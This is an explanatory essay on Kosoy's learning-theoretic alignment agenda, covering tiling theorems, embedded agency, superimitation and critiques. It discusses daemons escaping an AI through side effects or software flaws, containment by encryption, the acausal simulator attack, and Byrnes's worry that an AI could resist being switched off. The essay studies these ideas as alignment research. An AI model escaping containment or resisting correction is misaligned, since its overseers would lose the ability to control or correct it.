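The designers' proof normally assumes that the algorithm keeps running, so the model has to include any action that would replace the algorithm. In a 2018 essay, Kosoy proposed treating any event that destroys the agent or changes its code as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward for that state is the expected utility of a universe that continues without the original agent. One difficulty Kosoy noted is that the agent can't learn from experience to avoid such a state, because once it has entered one, it can no longer use what it learned.

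In the same essay, she described self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent. The state of the world includes which version is in control, and that version can hand control to another. A guarantee for such games would also apply to self-modification. She thought that treating any change to the utility function as a trap might make it possible to assume that all the players cooperate.

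Shared goals don't guarantee that the versions coordinate well. If both must pick a convention, and matching on the worse one is still better than a mismatch, each may pick the worse one because it expects the other to.

Kosoy did not treat self-improvement as a priority. She found the idea of very rapid recursive improvement intriguing but wrote that it had little rigorous support and that the first general AI might not improve itself this way. An AI that already ran in polynomial time with nearly the best possible regret would gain mainly by adapting its algorithm to its hardware. Each gain would speed up the next, but the best possible implementation sets a limit. She left open whether improvement could be exponential for a while before reaching that limit.

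Kosoy has since sketched a definition of recursive self-improvement for metacognitive agents. Each hypothesis about computations comes with a prior over more detailed hypotheses, which works as advice on what to try next. An agent meets the definition if it can learn that a hypothesis is true and then use the attached prior to learn faster. Its hypothesis class therefore has to include statements such as "the belief that this program describes is true", and these can't be much more complex than the hypotheses they come from. An agent like this could become a better learner without replacing its basic algorithm. Kosoy doesn't give an algorithm that satisfies the definition.

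### Changes that can't be undone

Now suppose the patch is permanent and the AI has to decide at the start whether to install it. This is the two-button problem again, which no learning algorithm can solve without further information.

Kosoy recognized that dangerous self-modifications are traps, and she proposed delegative reinforcement learning as the remedy. At first, the AI would only suggest modifications, and a human adviser would approve one only if it came with an explanation in ordinary language of why it was safe and useful. Kosoy expected these explanations to be honest because the AI would choose them from those the adviser might have written.

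The regret bound for delegation assumes an adviser who never enters a trap, which is even less realistic when the adviser must judge the code of a system more capable than they are. People also write sincere explanations that are wrong. If the AI may use only explanations its adviser could have produced, it can propose only improvements that a person could understand and justify. This may be a good restriction, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the successors that the Vingean principle is about.

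The AI might instead test a successor by running it internally. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs does no irreversible harm, but a capable successor is more likely than most programs to be an exception. Kosoy argues that programs in the Simulator are harmless during training because they receive no observations from outside, but a realistic test of a successor would have to supply some.

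The 2018 essay suggested leaving the side effects of computation to Knightian uncertainty. The agent's hypothesis would still be true, but it would guarantee only what the agent could achieve under the worst side effects it allowed. A learning guarantee thus replaces a proof of soundness only when the agent can test a change and reverse it, or ask somebody who knows.

### The case for studying tiling directly

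An agent has to judge a permanent change before trying it, and tiling theorems concern that judgement. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the problem, Demski also argued that tiling is a severe test for decision theories, eliminating many that would otherwise look good.

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its causal effects, fails the test. An agent that follows this theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but if it could rewrite itself before Omega predicted its choice, it would become an agent that takes only one.

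*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust between two "agent-moments", each of which is an agent at the time of a single decision. The first trusts the second if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the second. The two moments can belong to different agents. If the first is a human and the second an AI, the definition describes part of the alignment problem. If the first is an AI and the second a human, it describes an AI that doesn't try to stop or manipulate the people who want to change it.

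Demski and colleagues prove their results for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In a standard example, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but an updateless agent pays anyway because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

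Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, its expected winnings are $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green, so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and presses green both times.

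### Three theorems about updateless agents

Every tiling theorem has to assume that the world is fair, because agents in an unfair world could lose utility just for not modifying themselves. For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

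They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has no second decision to trust. UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one calculation, which is too large for any real agent to do.

Their second theorem concerns UDT 1.0 and assumes that the agent has no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with this assumption, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

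The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0 and has the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose a robot could rewire itself at noon so that it is bound to turn left in the evening. The proof compares this plan with leaving its circuits alone:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then turning left anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a noon action without rewiring and an evening action.
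3. The robot may not know which evening action belongs to the best combination, but it expects an action chosen as the best to be worth at least that much.
4. It also expects the evening action that its usual rule selects to be the one that belongs to the best combination.
5. It knows that it will follow its usual rule in the evening.

Leaving the circuits alone is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring them. The robot doesn't need to know whether it will turn left or right, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle.

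The theorem allows only modifications that fix with certainty the agent's response to one observation and don't lead to further modifications. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits, but expect some to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe in finite time all the consequences of changing itself permanently. Kosoy reached a similar conclusion through learning theory.

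Step 3 is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Other steps require the agent to have reliable beliefs about its own beliefs, which is hard to arrange without contradiction. Demski and colleagues call all these results "mathematical sketches".

The theorem concludes only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent could still remove a safeguard. The theorem also doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. A badly mistaken agent can therefore trust its successors completely, whereas a regret bound would account for the reward it lost through its mistakes.

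### Tiling with limited computation

A realistic version needs an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which is hard to combine with updateless reasoning. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has done little computation by then.

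One aim is for the agent to use what it has learned except where there is a good reason not to. An example is a variant of Omega's coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the chance of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay when h is below 10/11.

If 20 practice tosses all land heads, the chance of another head is 21/22. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, paying loses $5 on average, so the agent should refuse. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay. The agent should update on the practice tosses exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account.

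Nobody has worked out how to get this behaviour for evidence that comes from calculation. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation, because an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that states all those beliefs is longer than any sentence to which the agent has assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified logical induction so that it also assigns probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification and a few further conditions would give a better tiling theorem.

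A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption in step 3. The agent may undervalue its later choice by some amount, provided that the running average of this amount goes to zero as it learns. That would bring tiling closer to learning theory, but the average can go to zero even if occasional errors stay large. For example, an agent that seriously undervalued its later choices only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would do so at just 11 of the first 1,024 steps. At any of those steps it might still want to rewrite itself, and a single permanent change can do lasting damage.

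Demski is also trying to improve the theorems by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate, an idea from Garrabrant that he describes in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025). In his MATS project, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This question is closer to alignment than whether an agent trusts itself.

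### Four problems of embedded agency

Tiling is part of the study of embedded agency. An embedded agent belongs to the world it acts on, so it is smaller than that world and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The learning-theoretic programme offers something on each, but it has many more proven results on some than on others.

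Decision theory for embedded agents concerns what it means to choose when copies or predictions of the agent may exist elsewhere. The programme has theorems about Newcomb's problem and similar games, and Kosoy knows of no way to reproduce its treatment of them with the other approaches to nonrealizability. In 2018 she expected decision theory to be mostly solved, or to disappear as a problem, once a theory could handle value learning, self-modification and environments more complex than the agent. The programme still has no theorem about self-modification.

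World-models are difficult because the agent has to represent a world that contains the agent and is too large to fit inside it. The programme has regret bounds for learning partial laws, mostly in bandits and short episodes. For worlds that contain the agent's own program, infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a definition and some theorems about the definition's consistency, but no bound on how well the agent learns.

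Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to a more capable one. It includes tiling and a human's decision to rely on an AI. The programme has a theorem about learning from an adviser, but only Kosoy's 2018 suggestions about an AI that builds its own successor.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. The 2018 essay discussed it under the name "daemons", which are agents that arise inside an AI's reasoning and pursue their own goals. The programme has a plan for dealing with them but no theorem that covers the general case.

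Kosoy distinguished daemons that act through the AI's normal outputs from those that escape through physical side effects or flaws in its software. The simulators behind the acausal attack are of the first kind. She expected delegation to stop them, unless the AI was already overwhelmingly confident in their hypothesis.

She suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption to guard against daemons that escape by other routes. This encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, so a daemon inside could neither read nor usefully alter its surroundings. The method relies on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and it assumes that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate whatever physics the daemon can reach. It would also make the AI much slower, perhaps too slow to compete with unsafe systems. As an alternative, she proposed formally verifying that the hardware and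 software leak very little information, and then showing that the AI would defeat any daemon limited to that leak. She did not know what form the second argument would take.

### Worlds with other agents

An agent that meets other agents as complex as itself can't simply include them in its hypotheses. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each agent needs to assign at least a small probability to the truth about the other.

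Reflective oracles, which Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed in research at MIRI, are one answer. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above some threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold.

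Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time.

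Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build agents that can reason about one another without an endless regress. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the agents must all use the same reflective oracle, even though many exist.

Two drivers, Alice and Bob, approach each other on an unmarked road. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. One oracle predicts that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. Each prediction is consistent, because a driver who believes it will act on it. But if Alice consults the first oracle and Bob the second, she keeps left, he keeps right, and they crash. The solution works only if somebody has coordinated the agents' designs in advance, which is unlikely for AI systems from rival developers and impossible for an AI and a human.

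Physicalism makes it easier for the two drivers to coordinate if they are copies of the same agent with the same history, because the universe then runs one program on one input in two places. The agent evaluates a policy by what happens when every such copy follows it, so both drivers keep to the same side. A selfish agent under the 2021 theory would still judge the result by the copy that fares best, so it might accept a policy that is terrible for the other.

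Infra-Bayesianism allows agents with different designs to each learn a partial law about the other and leave the rest of its behaviour open, so neither needs a complete simulation of the other. Kosoy noted in 2018 that this leads to the standard solution in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and pessimism about the opponent is appropriate. The drivers, however, aren't opponents, and one who assumes the worst about the other has no reason to prefer either side of the road.

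Learning doesn't automatically fix this, because each driver is learning about someone who is also learning. If Alice and Bob start on different sides and each copies what the other did last time, they swap sides after every crash and crash again. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes looking for guarantees that cover several agents at once. Such a guarantee could be that the agents' behaviour converges to a particular solution of the game, or that each agent eventually receives at least a certain expected utility.

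## From the theory to an alignment proposal

Kosoy's proposal for applying the theory to alignment is called computational superimitation. The AI would treat its user as a computation, infer the user's goals from that computation, and pursue them better than the user can. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this proposal. She expects the same theory to help analyse other approaches, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. She describes superimitation mainly to show one way the theory could lead to a complete solution.

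As far as she can tell, her proposal is also the only one that explains how to keep hostile agents from arising inside the AI's own reasoning. It puts no limits on what the AI may know or do, and it doesn't require people to understand the AI's plans. With that much freedom, the AI would be very useful if it inferred the right goals, but a mistake about them would make it very dangerous.

### Imitating a goal instead of a performance

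If a chess player often loses the queen by accident, an ordinary imitator would lose it too, but a superimitator would infer that the player wants to win, and would play better. Inverse reinforcement learning, the established field of inferring goals from behaviour, usually aims only to match a person's performance or to remove random errors from it.

Kosoy points out that an imitator can presumably infer a goal exactly only from an agent that pursues it perfectly, and nobody can improve on such an agent. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. The imitator therefore needs some advantage over the agent.

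One option is to give the imitator more actions and observations, but an AI with the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is not the same as a person doing so. Kosoy prefers to give it faster hardware, using her model of a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their outputs. The imitator would then have the user's goals and more time to think about them.

### From a universe to one person's goals

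The AI also has to find the person it should imitate. A camera shows what somebody did, but not what they would have done in other situations. It's unclear where a person's inputs and outputs are. They could be light on the retina and movements of the muscles, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain. If the AI gets its data from sensors on the muscles, it may learn to imitate the sensors rather than the person.

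Kosoy's answer is to look for the program that the person is, because a program specifies what the person would do in every situation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. find the programs that the universe runs;
2. pick out those that are agents;
3. pick out the user among the agents, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
4. infer the user's utility function.

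It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by the utility function of the user in that hypothesis.

To explain how the AI could identify its user, Kosoy imagines that it is first switched on in a room with one person. The person reads everything the AI writes on a terminal, and the AI watches the person through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, and no other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI early in its history. The theory would describe this loop in terms of computations, where one program's output helps determine which inputs the other runs on. The room must not contain any other agents, and the designers have to set the threshold for agency correctly. Otherwise, Kosoy notes, the AI could mistake something else in the room, such as an insect, for the user.

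The AI would infer the user's goals only from the period before it began to influence the user, so it would gain nothing by making the user easier to please. A short period is enough in principle, because the program that ran then already determines how the user would have responded to situations that never came up. However, several programs may fit the same past, and Kosoy suggests choosing between them by simplicity.

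An earlier version, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), looked for agents that had helped bring the AI into existence and used a classifier to decide which of them were likely users. Kosoy worried that the definition of a precursor might have major flaws, and she had no concrete plan for building the classifier. The causal loop version simplifies the problem by assuming a single user. She does not work out how to handle groups of people, which is a large omission for an AI powerful enough to affect everyone.

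The steps differ greatly in how far the mathematics has got.

| Step | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Find the running programs | An exact definition, the bridge transform, for finitely many programs |
| Find the agents | An exact but provisional measure that ignores running time |
| Find the user | A sketch based on the causal loop |
| Infer the user's goals | A candidate rule, with no proof that it gives a unique answer |
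| Pursue those goals | A description of what to maximize, with no algorithm for doing so |

Even the first two steps don't yet fit together, because Kosoy hasn't settled whether the measure should treat the user as a Cartesian or a physicalist agent. The last step also has to combine the goals of different possible users. Kosoy suggests a refinement in which the AI also infers each possible user's prior and simulates a bargain between these users, with the policy chosen above as the outcome if they can't agree.

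### Measuring agency

The second step needs a test that separates agents from other programs. Kosoy's measure gives a policy π the score

g(π) = max over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. Here U is a possible goal, expressed as a computable utility function, and M is a universal computer, which determines a Solomonoff prior. "At least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π, according to that goal and prior. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, so K(U, M) is the complexity of the goal and prior together.

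A policy scores highly if, under some simple goal and prior, no simple policy does as well. Suppose the shortest version of a chess program takes 100,000 bits, and the goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior together take 2,000. If no program shorter than 60,000 bits plays as well, the chess program scores at least 60,000 − 2,000 = 58,000. Kosoy interprets the score roughly as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

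The measure also prevents a policy from scoring highly under the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does. Only a policy that behaves like the chess program fully achieves this goal, so K(π′) is about 100,000 bits. But the goal has to include a description of the program's behaviour, so specifying it also takes about 100,000 bits, and the difference is about zero. No policy can score much more than its own complexity, so a stone can't score highly under any goal, because its behaviour takes only a few bits to describe.

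Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used arguments like the trivial goal to claim that behaviour alone essentially can't reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees, and her measure excludes more than the trivial goal. For example, it gives a low score to the theory that the chess program wants to lose and is extremely bad at it, because a very short program that always resigns immediately would achieve that goal at least as well. This reasoning depends on the assumption that agents are usually good at getting what they want, so someone who doubts that this is true of people will not accept the answer for human users.

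Another advantage of the score over Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is that changing the universal computer used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant, however complex the policy is. AIXI's score is infinite because no program does as well as AIXI. Kosoy also conjectures that a simple random process can't be expected to produce highly agentic policies. A long table of random moves is complex, but that complexity doesn't help it achieve any goal.

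### Two problems with the measure

The chess example left out running time. A program that searches every line of play to the end might need only 500 bits in addition to the 2,000 that describe the goal. It would run for longer than the age of the universe but play perfectly. Under the goal of winning, its score is only about 500. The other program's score also falls to about 500, because this 2,500-bit program plays at least as well.

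A commenter made a more general version of this objection. An explicit optimizer has a goal, a general search procedure and a number that sets how long to search. A few symbols can specify an enormous number, so the optimizer can be very powerful and still very simple. Kosoy agreed that this matters and said she expected the current measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count computing time as part of complexity, which would make the exhaustive search a complex policy. She has suggested a possible basis for such a measure, but it depends on a usable simplicity prior, which nobody has found.

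The second problem concerns the goals that the AI infers. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI behaves identically under two computable utility functions, the functions must be essentially the same, meaning that near any complete history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Another commenter asked whether one could slightly change the utility function far from anything the agent does without changing the agent's behavior. In Go, for example, giving a strange losing position a value of −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy.

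Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If the agent never takes a certain action, one can set the utility of everything that follows it to zero, and the agent will still avoid the action. She suggested possible repairs, and a weaker version may be true. The failure matters for superimitation because an AI would have options its user lacks. If a person avoids two outcomes because something better is available, their choices may not show which of the two is worse, and an AI that can reach only those two would need to know which is worse.

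### What would count as aligned

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. A user choosing which AI to run would want this, since no other choice could be better by the user's own standards.

The AI could have better beliefs than the user, but even if it starts from the user's beliefs, it can make better decisions by collecting more evidence. Suppose a patient thinks that only one of two treatments will work, and that there is a 70 per cent chance it is treatment A. Choosing A immediately gives the patient a 70 per cent chance of a cure. An AI with the same beliefs that can first run a conclusive test will choose correctly every time, so the patient should prefer to let the AI decide.

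The criterion requires the AI to have the right goals, which is close to what alignment researchers call outer alignment, and to start from beliefs sufficiently like the user's. Kosoy argues that the second requirement implies inner alignment, the absence of hostile agents that form within the AI as it learns. An AI whose initial beliefs are too different from its user's could settle on a hypothesis, or learned model, that the user would never have accepted, including one that contains a hostile agent. In the acausal attack, for example, imagined simulators win an AI's trust by predicting its observations. In another example, an AI simulates a dangerous agent because it is certain that its internal computations have no side effects, and the agent escapes.

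The criterion doesn't require corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural concept and expects it to be hard to formalize. She thinks weaker versions may be possible, such as a rule that the AI should never do anything the user expects to turn out worse than if the user acted alone. Without such a safeguard, an AI that had inferred the wrong goals would have no separate reason to accept correction.

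### Will the AI and its user agree?

The argument about beliefs depends on what Kosoy calls the physicalist agreement conjecture. Under this conjecture, two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents in the same universe will develop similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture is informal, partly because these agents have no update rule and so no well-defined updated beliefs. One would have to define agreement by the agents' behavior.

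Two Cartesian agents can disagree even if their priors are formally identical, because each prior describes its owner's own actions and observations. Simulators have more reason to target a powerful AI (Alice) than its user (Bob), so Alice assigns a higher probability to being in a simulation than Bob does. If Bob also comes to believe that he is in a simulation, he will probably imagine different simulators, who are interested in him.

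Physicalist agents expect to experience whatever the universe computes about them. If Alice, an AI, observes Bob closely, anyone who simulates her experiences has to simulate Bob as well. Bob then expects to find himself in the simulation created to fool Alice. The two therefore give similar weight to the hostile hypothesis that they are in this simulation, and it no longer influences Alice much more than it influences Bob.

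This argument could fail if the simulators use a crude copy of the user that fools the AI but that the user wouldn't recognize as themselves. Kosoy is unsure whether this is possible, since the copy would have to look exactly like the real person to the AI. She suggests that the agent detector could accept crude copies too. The argument could also fail if people aren't physicalist agents, because the conjecture wouldn't apply to them. Kosoy has considered building an AI whose hypotheses give a special place to the user instead of the AI itself, but this idea is at a very early stage.

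The priors may also differ too much. If the AI's prior favours the simulators' hypothesis much more than the user's prior does, shared evidence won't reduce the difference as long as that hypothesis and the true one predict the same observations. Kosoy accepts that the difference between priors matters in a world with traps, though perhaps not critically.

The AI and its user could also agree on a false belief. If both came to believe in the simulators, the AI could give in to the simulators' demands and still meet the criterion. The physicalist prior therefore has to make such hypotheses improbable.

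### Should research start from desired properties?

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes examined the wider programme in 2021, before Kosoy published her account of superimitation. He distinguished two approaches to safe AI. Many researchers start from an algorithm that could plausibly lead to general AI, such as a neural network or something like the brain, and ask how it could go wrong. Kosoy starts from a property that would make an AI safe and looks for algorithms that provably have it. Byrnes considered this difference fairly small in itself, because anyone who proves something useful about an algorithm has also identified a desirable property.

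Byrnes was more concerned that the failures safety researchers worry about hardly appear in Kosoy's proofs. In her approach, an AI won't seize control of its off switch, because doing so would lead to a bad outcome, and the regret bound rules out bad outcomes. Byrnes couldn't find a mistake in this reasoning, but he suspected that it hid the hard part of the problem. He argued that if a type of algorithm tends to develop its own goals, nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for it without dealing with that tendency directly.

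Kosoy compared this with cryptography, where a proof covers every attack within the assumptions of the model, so nobody has to list the attacks. She uses the failures to check whether the assumptions in her models exclude a problem. The acausal attack, for instance, led her to formulate the problem of the privileged observer.

Byrnes also doubted that an AI could reach human ability by adjusting the weights of a list of hypotheses. To judge whether an essay idea is good before its human partner writes it down, an AI must be able to come up with the idea itself. Byrnes thinks this takes a system that is rewarded for useful thoughts and actively seeks them. Such a system might resist being switched off just so that it could keep improving its understanding.

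Kosoy agreed that learning involves this kind of search and said she was trying to formalize it in her work on metacognitive agents. She also denied assuming any particular kind of algorithm. She claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those based on deep learning, has low regret relative to some natural prior, even if nobody can yet describe that prior.

Kosoy answers the objection that her theory covers only passive reasoners, but Byrnes's prediction about the proofs remains plausible. Her proposal for metacognitive agents does not account for the side effects of internal computations, and a search that develops its own goals could cause harm through those side effects.

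### Do people have utility functions?

The objection that people have no utility function is more serious for superimitation, because the AI has to find one. Kosoy answers that anyone who talks about an "aligned" or "safe" AI already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values, and that anyone choosing between designs assumes people can act on those values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

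Some critics think that a person is several agents, or has preferences that change over time, as when someone always plans to start saving next month. Kosoy would extend the theory if necessary but prefers to understand the simplest model first. She also thinks the parts of a person may cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent.

Her argument shows that alignment research needs some account of human values, but not that one utility function is accurate enough for a powerful AI to maximize. Astronomers know that the vagueness of the sun's edge hardly affects their calculations, whereas nobody has a similar estimate of how much harm an AI could do by optimizing a slightly wrong description of a person.

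### The distance from deep learning

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, while most of the programme's theorems concern simple bandits or agents with unlimited computing power. Kosoy proposes to connect the two through a rich but tractable simplicity prior, which researchers have yet to find. This prior has to exploit the way the world divides into parts, because even 100 objects with two states each have about 10³⁰ joint states. She thinks it plausible that neural networks such as transformers already learn according to a prior like this. If so, a theory of deep learning would help to identify it. She gives work on this theory lower priority because many academics already do it and because a breakthrough could make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe.

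The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes two of these questions in its Alignment Project's research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* cites Kosoy's work. The first question is how to find a computable simplicity prior with efficient planning, so that proofs apply to systems that run on the largest available hardware. The second is how to bound the performance of agents that run programs internally, and AISI notes that leading AI systems already execute code and call other models. AISI knows of no earlier work on either question. Their inclusion suggests that the problems matter to people concerned with current systems, but also that no one has yet connected them to those systems.

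### Racing against 2028

Under Kosoy's plan for superimitation, researchers would first find fairly good solutions to the five gaps in AIXI. They would then turn the informal proposal into a rigorous toy model and gradually replace its unrealistic assumptions. The next stage would be a model that people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, for example if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years to train the system. Engineers would build a real system only after further improvements and answers from other sciences. In 2023, Kosoy placed the proposal at the informal stage.

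OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target for the same year, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says that, by its own measurements, it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI may miss the target, and people there still choose the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But if the company comes close to its target, very capable AI will arrive long before Kosoy's plan is complete.

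The same systems could speed up the plan. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, though it warns that progress on safety may not keep pace. One reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked who was thinking hard about what large numbers of automated researchers should do, and suggested that these researchers work on Kosoy's problems. Another thought AIXI-style safety theory was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automating research.

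The first reader's suggestion works best for problems that are already stated precisely. GPT-6 Astra, for example, improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, and mathematicians can check the proof of such a bound line by line. Much of superimitation still lacks the definitions a proof would need. An automated researcher could propose a definition of "the user" or "the user's goals", but no proof can establish that it captures what people mean. People would have to judge that themselves, and if they didn't trust the AI, they would also have to check the definition for subtle errors.
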